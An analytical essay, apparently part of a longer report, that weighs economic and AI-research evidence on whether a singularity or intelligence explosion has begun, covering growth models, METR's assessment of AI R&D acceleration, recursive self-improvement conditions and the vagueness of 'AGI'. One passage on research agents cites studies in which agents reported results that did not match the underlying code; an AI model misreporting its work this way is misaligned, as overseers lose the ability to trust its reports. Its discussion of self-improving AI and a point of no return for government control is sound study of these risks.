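Von Foerster and colleagues thought their forecast was safer than earlier ones would have been. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, while they themselves had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That percentage counts years since the time of Christ, but they were also extrapolating population from about three billion to infinity. Two thousand years of data gave them good evidence about populations of up to three billion but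 none about how richer, more urban parents would behave. They expected critics to worry about food and answered that technology had always kept up. They were largely right about food, but their curve failed because the link between prosperity and births broke.

None of this shows that every extrapolated singularity is false. Their title included the condition "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", and growth really had accelerated for a very long time. But anyone who extrapolates a similar curve today has to identify the feedback that drives it and check that feedback directly, because the curve can keep fitting the data after the feedback has stopped.

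### From people to output

A 1993 model by Michael Kremer, which Ord summarises, offers an explanation for the earlier acceleration in growth. A larger population produces more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population. On this account, the acceleration stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, because better technology no longer produced more people to have ideas. AI might restore the loop if output could buy more machines that do research. Li and colleagues therefore describe hyperbolic growth as having returned, "this time as a hypothesis about software".

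Hanson describes the same long-run history of world output as a series of exponential modes rather than a hyperbola. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, in somewhat under a thousand years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. If the next change were as large as the earlier two, output might double in a matter of weeks. Output never becomes infinite in this account, and the criterion for a singularity is a jump to a much shorter doubling time. The forecast is weak because two transitions provide very little evidence for the size of a third.

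Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of growth explosion in their work on AI and economic growth. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in Ord's A·log(A) case. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They also explained why neither might happen even if AI automated most tasks. If some essential tasks stay slow, they hold back the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes.

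Whether this bottleneck holds depends on the model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy where using machines generates data, the data make machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. Alone, data or capital can deliver only finite growth, but together they can make output unbounded in finite time. This can happen even if capital and labour start as complements, because better data eventually let machines replace people within each task. The paper proves that a singularity is possible under these assumptions, but does not establish whether real data are that productive.

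### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of such a process in American statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he first circulated in 2015. He defined an economic singularity as the crossing of a boundary after which improvements in information technology and AI make growth rise rapidly, and he set the threshold at 20% growth a year. Kendiukhov points out that this definition covers any large acceleration, whether or not the curve reaches infinity at a particular date.

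The mechanism depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, then when machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers, firms increase their use of machines relative to workers by more than 10%, so capital's share of income rises. As that share approaches 100%, the number of workers matters less, and output grows about as fast as people can build and improve machines. The Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

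Nordhaus checked the theory's six predictions against data that ran to about 2014. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs related checks every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The version of 1 July 2026 keeps three of his tests and adds others.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped as hard to measure |
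| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because it could point either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive, but more than a century away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Statistics miss a growing amount of productivity | Negative | Dropped for now as hard to measure |

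Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rate two of the 12 indicators in their tracker as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and they "see no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output and energy use are still growing at around their historical average rates, although electricity generation has risen slightly faster than usual. The researchers rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition and as mild evidence in the July edition. Interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they then have less reason to save, but heavy government borrowing can also raise them.

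The two "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than they sound, because an indicator can be rated strong just by continuing to rise at its old pace. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to the years up to 2019, hold it flat from 2010, and estimate how unusual the latest figures would be if the indicator had not risen since. By their own description, both capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets were rated strong because they kept rising at their old pace. The method is reasonable for tracking how far the economy has moved towards one run by capital, but poor for detecting whether something changed in 2026. Output and productivity growth are better suited to that, and they have not moved.

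The disagreement over the fourth test also affects Nordhaus's score. He expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford researchers reply that in a real explosion each machine would produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output might fall. If they are right, one of his negative results is not evidence against a singularity. His productivity result still counts against one, but only for the period he studied.

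Both sets of tests could miss very rapid improvement inside a laboratory, because new systems could leave almost no trace in national accounts until firms put them to use. Firms took decades to do this with electricity. A negative result is therefore strong evidence against an economic singularity but only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion in its first months.

### Growth markers and current figures

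Others have proposed simpler markers. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the real benchmark for AI would be the world economy growing at 10%, rather than a company's claim to have reached AGI. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If it does, people would have several years of clear warning from economic growth.

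World output currently grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 10% it would double in just over seven years, at about 19% in four, and at 30% in under three. The world economy's annual growth has never come close to 10%, so any of these higher rates would be hard to mistake for an ordinary boom.

In the 40-year example at the start of this section, growth reaches Nadella's 10% in year 20, Nordhaus's 20% in year 30 and Davidson's 30% in year 33. The first four-year doubling ends in year 30, more than six years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the answer to Christiano's question is yes. For the first 20 years, the economy would have looked merely prosperous, even though its output was heading towards infinity. Slow growth today therefore can't rule out a later singularity, but it is evidence against the claim that one is already visible in output.

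The most encouraging recent figure for believers is an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Revised statistics had cut the year's job gains from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI's benefits were finally arriving. Several months later, his lab's tracker showed no break in labour productivity growth. The estimate and the tracker's result are compatible, because a single good year can fall within normal variation. Even if growth stayed at 2.7%, it would be an improvement of a size rich countries have seen before, and far short of Nadella's marker.

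### Stripe's date

In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe's founders made an unusually precise claim: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, but said they had seen an inflection in several established trends, including "a huge increase in the rate of new firm creation".

This is better than most of the year's declarations because it refers to something that can be counted. The company is also well placed to observe it, since it serves more than five million businesses and handles payments worth almost 2% of world output. Net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41% higher than a year before. New platforms joined through one of its services at more than twice the previous year's rate, and its service for setting up companies accounted for over a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware.

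But the figures in the letter don't support the date. An inflection is a change in a growth rate, so showing one requires a series of data from before and after January. The letter gives growth over the previous year, which could reflect a break on 1 January, a rise that began in the autumn, or growth that was already fast. Stripe was already growing fast in 2025, when payments on its platform rose by 34% to $1.9 trillion, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The step from 34% to 41% doesn't show an inflection, because the first figure measures customers' payments and the second measures Stripe's own revenue.

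Stripe's customers are also not a representative sample of the economy, as its founders acknowledge, because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Of the 50 AI companies on a Forbes list, 88% use it. An AI boom would therefore raise Stripe's figures much more than national output, and so would winning customers from competitors. National figures on new firms would avoid that problem, but they would still count companies rather than measure their output. AI makes it cheaper to start a company, and many new companies produce very little.

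By "we decided", the founders probably meant that they had chosen a planning assumption, which may be sensible for a payments company that expects many AI customers. It doesn't require any of the growth markers. Even their "quadrillion-dollar world", an economy about ten times the present size, would arrive in less than 80 years at today's 3% growth.

### Clark's $44 trillion

Clark gave his IMF audience a much larger number, saying that one of Anthropic's economic models put US output at $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains how Anthropic's economists reached this figure. They treat each job as a bundle of tasks, which AI may speed up, take over or leave alone, and then make assumptions about what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it. They published three scenarios, in 2025 prices.

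| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest: an effect like the internet's | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial: AI can do half of all knowledge work | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme: AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% higher |

*Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) describes growth in the first scenario as gradual, like growth the country has seen before. Clark cited the third scenario. He conceded that it "sounds very outlandish" and said it assumed that the technology would keep improving, according to *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026).

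The extreme scenario assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, firms adopt them rapidly across knowledge work, and almost no new knowledge tasks appear for people to do. Because the model assumes recursive self-improvement, the $44 trillion figure can't be evidence that such improvement is happening. Policymakers can still use the figure to plan taxes or welfare in case it does happen. Financial Express stresses that the figure is not a prediction.

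The scenario is also milder than the word "singularity" suggests. Asianet Newsable gives current US output as $30.77 trillion. Reaching $44.4 trillion in four years would take average growth of a little under 10% a year, and the model's annual rate reaches 15%. A 15% rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, and would meet Nadella's marker if the whole world achieved it. It still falls short of Nordhaus's 20% and the 19% needed for a four-year doubling, and is half of Davidson's 30%.

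## Tests from AI improving AI

Measuring AI research directly might reveal an acceleration that national accounts miss, and people on both sides of the dispute accept this kind of test. Sidley and Rosman both use it but disagree about the result, and Russell relied on it when he denied that the singularity had come. The intelligence explosion that Good and Chalmers describe depends on AI improving itself. This self-improvement takes place inside companies that keep records, so it is also easier to check than a claim about the end of the human era.

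But "AI improving AI" can mean at least four different conditions:

1. AI helps people do AI research.
2. AI does most of the research.
3. AI does the research without people.
4. Each gain in capability speeds up the next, by enough that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips.

Willison's definition needs only the first condition, while Russell had the third in mind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a progress report from the autumn of 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Meeting the first condition can be enough to satisfy that definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A laboratory could therefore meet OpenAI's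 definition without meeting Anthropic's.

The first three conditions are successive steps, but the fourth, which Cunningham and colleagues call "self-sustaining acceleration", is separate. AI could replace every researcher and progress could still slow down if each discovery were much harder to make than the last. Cunningham and colleagues object on this ground to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Progress could also accelerate in a laboratory full of people if each new model raised their output enough.

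### Returns to research

Whether the fourth condition holds depends largely on how quickly discoveries get harder. Researchers summarise this as r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles, with the stock of chips held fixed.

Suppose AI does all the research. One doubling of capability then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the work needed for each doubling is 2^(1/r) times the work needed for the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has become twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

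2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third | 9.5 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Tenth | 4.2 | 12 | 57 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. That takes a little over six years if r is 1.2 and nearly 25 years if r is 0.8. In the first two or three years, an observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart by the pace of progress alone.

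Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used estimates of r to calculate how fast an explosion could be. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. From these, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

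That 76% is lower than the formula above would give, because the averaged estimates imply that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done. This is odd, since Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the work done, the same r of about 1.4 would give 82%, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The conclusion would still hold, but it would fail if r were below 1, and the uncertainty ranges for two of the three subfields extend well below 1.

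The data behind r are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of what looks like better software may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and this omission would make the estimates too low. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software efficiency has physical limits.

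### Chips, experiments and waiting

The formula assumes that AI researchers never wait for anything, but in practice they need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. Chan and colleagues calculate that a leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least a million top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. But a million researchers sharing one company's chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

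How serious this limit is depends on how large the experiments have to be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. Better algorithms don't remove the limit, because they make experiments and large training runs more efficient by the same factor. The limit is much weaker if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues call the evidence that they can mixed. One result against this is an estimate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that some methods help only when run with a lot of computing power.

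Training time also limits how quickly AI can improve AI. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and this delay acts like the generation time in Ord's argument. Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model, though nobody knows how far that can go. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay in a mathematical model of the loop, along with the rising difficulty of further progress and the share of each gain that reaches the next round of research.

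Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that then stops. Suppose two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. Total use falls by almost half, then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck when Claude began producing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

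### How much faster research has become

The best evidence that AI helps with AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks on it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

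The main calculation, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, gave a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, while stressing how uncertain that figure was. If both figures are right, Anthropic without AI would now be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

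Lorica notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Either the field as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic has, or the choice of models strongly affects the result. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

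Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

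Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", marked by a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that from her reading of the report and the policy, this threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She may be right, but a doubling lies in the middle of METR's range, so the evidence can't settle it. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure of 1.9 was higher than 1.7 because it included unreleased models, so the rise across the three figures may not show that progress is accelerating.

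Employees give much larger estimates. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from the model Mythos Preview, and in informal polls in October some put the gain from the latest model as high as twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Estimates also differ on how much employees would have to speed up to double overall progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a fortyfold acceleration of human work, disputes it, and guesses that about fivefold would be enough. METR's later report supports Redwood's objection. If the pace has doubled mainly because of AI, the doubling can't have required a fortyfold gain, since the highest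 gain employees reported was twelvefold.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the most direct measurement of the second condition, estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads while people supervise only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That is a remarkable rise for five months, but 26% is still well short of most of the research.

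The index and Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code seem to conflict because they measure different things. Even when Claude writes the code, someone still has to decide what it should do and whether the result means anything. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* adds that AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less well understood than human engineers' code, so even the gain in engineering is smaller than the amount of code suggests.

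Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the index that its own models had made the ratings. A share of work also doesn't show how important that work was. A model could lead dozens of routine jobs while people had the few ideas that mattered. What staff told METR in interviews suggests this, as they said that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. On present evidence, AI does most of the coding at Anthropic but not most of the research.

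OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of the work done. If people give an agent only easy tasks, it might succeed at half of them and still do very little of the research.

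### What AI can do without people

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The Critical level requires fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that speed sustained for several months. OpenAI says that people are still central to its research.

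An agent that fails at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far from the Critical level. The High level is harder to rule out because it concerns assistance. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The companies' markers also differ widely, so a laboratory that doubled its pace would reach Anthropic's marker for dramatic acceleration but not OpenAI's, which is a fivefold increase.

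METR's time horizons measure how much a model can do alone on tasks with clear answers. Chan and colleagues report that horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR can't determine a model's horizon without tasks long enough that the model fails at them. The estimates also depend on statistical choices, which Alexander Barry examined for METR in March 2026. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

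Even an accurate time horizon would not show why models are improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links the acceleration of 2024 to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to more training by trial and error. People introduced those methods. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again once this kind of training uses a sizeable share of computing budgets. A faster trend could therefore come from self-improvement or from a single good idea that is still producing gains.

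AI research may still need people for their research taste, the ability to choose good problems and experiments and draw the right conclusions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of this ability separately from coding skill. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model, Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline score in half the expert's computing time has a compute multiplier of 2.

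The best of the 20 models, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. This is good evidence that models can now choose experiments about as well as specialists on small, clearly scored problems. Leading research is often messier, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The stronger human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas the model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

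None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't establish that the models lack originality. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. More seriously, TasteVal supplies the problem, as *rTaste* (2026) points out, so it can't test whether a model would pick one worth solving.

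Agents that run research projects have shown other weaknesses. *rTaste* cites studies in which agents frequently failed to complete experiments, and in which they reported results that did not match the underlying code. It also cites work by Kirgis and colleagues that found agents were weak at judging when evidence is sufficient. No published result shows AI carrying out leading AI research without people, from choosing the problem to finishing the model, so the third condition remains unmet.

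### Whether each gain speeds the next

Cunningham and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to test the fourth condition. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if doubling the efficiency of algorithms improves AI enough to at least double research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency raises the index score by about four and a half points, so each point must add roughly 15% to research effort for acceleration to sustain itself.

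Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If the 16 points made staff four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold claim is very likely too high.

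The threshold is uncertain, though. They assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. If the true gain in productivity was only twofold, however, each point added just over 4%, and the condition fails with either efficiency estimate. The productivity figure matters as much as anything in the model, and it comes from asking employees. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, which would allow a much better estimate.

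METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled is consistent with this calculation. Cunningham, who also works at METR, considered what would happen if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing, whereas METR measured a company where both were still increasing. A lasting doubling of speed could also be a one-time increase. Showing that the fourth condition is met would require evidence that the speed-up itself keeps growing, and that AI rather than new chips is the cause. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

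TasteVal can support either view, depending on which of its measures one uses. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends probably differ because scores rise quickly at the start of a task and slowly near the end, so a model that does slightly better than an expert reaches the expert's final score many hours earlier. The compute multiplier is the relevant measure for judging whether chips will hold back AI research, because getting the same result from half the computing time is like having chips that run twice as fast. But if the next generation of AI depends on results that nobody has yet reached, the trend in quality is the better guide.

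When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the probability that improving research taste would be enough to cause a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in a company's largest projects as on eight small tasks.

Chan and colleagues concluded in September that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", but that newer systems were probably getting close. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their conclusion isn't independent confirmation. Clark signed the paper a month before his IMF lecture, where his criterion was the pace of science. The paper and the lecture are consistent, because that pace can rise a great deal even if the fourth condition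 isn't met.

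## Sharp threshold or gradual change

If AI research starts to accelerate by itself, progress can speed up without a sudden jump. Many people nevertheless picture a singularity as a discontinuity, as Eden (2016) did in *The Singularity Controversy*. But he allowed it to last anything from a few hours to several decades, and a discontinuity that lasts decades is hard to tell from gradual change. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose theory Eden discusses, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will emerge, but rejects the discontinuity. He sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the emergence of superintelligence above that of earlier complex systems.

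### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least four things. A jump in capability is a sudden rise in what the best systems can do, well beyond what people expected from earlier progress. A change in the rate of improvement barely affects what systems can do at first, but they improve faster from then on. A point of no return is the last moment at which people could still prevent some outcome. A conventional threshold, such as the legal age of adulthood, is a line people draw because they need one somewhere.

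Christiano's question about a four-year doubling of world output concerns a change in rate, while Stripe's founders chose 1 January by convention. Taken literally, Altman's "event horizon" is a point of no return. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it, so ordinary daily life is poor evidence against Altman's claim.

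A point of no return can occur on a smooth curve. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and that governments want to keep it below some dangerous level L, but need three years to agree on a limit and enforce it. They have to start by the time capability reaches L/8, because it will double three more times before the limit takes effect. The curve has no jump or bend at that point. If capability doubles every four months instead, it will double nine times in three years, so governments have to start by L/512. Faster progress therefore moves the point of no return to a lower level of capability, where systems still look harmless.

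The point of no return also depends on how quickly people can act. With yearly doublings, a government that needed only one year to act could wait until L/2. So anyone who claims we have passed the point of no return should say which outcome we can no longer prevent and how long preventing it would have taken.

### The date AGI arrived

One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step apparently proves that no amount of sand is a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites problem, after the Greek word for heap.

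AI training is an unusually literal example of gradual change. Developers train a model by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and they could save a copy after each one. In a series of a million such copies, the first might produce gibberish and the last might match people at every cognitive task.

1. The first copy is not AGI.
2. If one copy is not AGI, the next, which differs by a single small adjustment, is not AGI either.
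3. So the millionth copy is not AGI.

The conclusion contradicts the description of the last copy, so the argument must contain a mistake, most likely in the second premise. Three families of theories differ on why that premise fails and on whether there is a date on which AGI arrived.

According to epistemicism, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, exactly one adjustment turns a model into AGI, but nobody can know which. The boundary depends on how people use the term "AGI", and slightly different usage would have put it elsewhere, so anyone who named the right copy would only have been lucky. On this view, AGI arrives on an exact date, but an executive who announces that date is guessing. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that such loose usage could single out one copy in a million.

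Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it holds on every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the reasonable definitions put AGI's arrival at various dates between 2023 and 2030, then "AGI arrived by the end of 2030" is true, but "AGI arrived in September 2026" is neither true nor false. Some copy was first under every definition, so it is true that there was a first AGI, even though no particular copy was definitely the first. This is odd, and someone still has to decide which definitions are reasonable.

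Degree theories allow a statement to be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each adjustment makes "this is AGI" truer by about a millionth, then every instance of the second premise is very nearly true. The shortfalls add up over a million steps, so the conclusion can still be completely false. AGI would then arrive over a period instead of on a single date. Choosing the day the degree passes 0.5 would be another convention, and nobody has a good method for assigning the numbers.

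Real disagreements are messier than the single line of copies suggests, because people also care about different qualities. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI came with those language models, and he and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in 2023. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field of AGI research, says today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent one would learn from far less text. The two could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Ben Goertzel, another of the field's founders, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which suggests an exact date would matter little even if someone could find it.

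The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the approach to AGI with driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver from another state knows which way to go, but there is no obvious point at which to say the car has arrived. The forum post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* uses a similar comparison, a holiday in New York. People far away agree on the direction, but when they get close they have to ask whether they meant the state, the city or a particular Broadway theatre. The post concludes that the current disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows that it is close.

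This explains well how a word can be useful for decades and then stop being useful. It is weaker evidence that AGI is close, since people might also quarrel because the word was never clear, or because some of them gain from declaring success. *Four Phases of AGI* suggests a more practical response: separating AGI into phases that bring different risks and opportunities, instead of treating it as a single event. The change can be real even if its boundary is vague, just as day differs from night although nobody can name the second when one becomes the other.

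### How a measure can create a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing the task is then p^10.

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

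The number of correct steps rises modestly, from 8 to 9.9, while the share of finished tasks rises enough to turn a nearly useless system into a fairly reliable one. Both counts are accurate, but a customer who wants the job done without supervision cares about finished tasks. The jump in usefulness can therefore be real even when the underlying skill rises smoothly.

A pass mark makes gradual improvement look more abrupt than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a model's underlying score rises smoothly with its size, but the benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a fixed mark. Every model below a certain size gets 0 and every larger one gets 1, so the published results show a sudden jump.

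Researchers argued about this for several years under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) applied the term to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Typically, performance stayed near chance until models reached a critical size, then rose well above chance. Nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, so some people feared that dangerous skills might appear the same way.

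In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring produced most of these jumps. They used the formula above, replacing the number of steps with the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) that must all be right, and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models doing arithmetic. The ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in large models when they marked whole answers right or wrong, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the errors within the same answers. They also set many more questions and found that small models that had appeared unable to do the sums did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit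 only if the model ranks the correct option first.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, showed that the choice of scoring method can't explain every apparent threshold. They trained more than 30 models and compared each model's results on 12 sets of questions with its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the exam questions were scored with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. But scores climbed gradually after that point, so this looks more like a change in rate than a jump.

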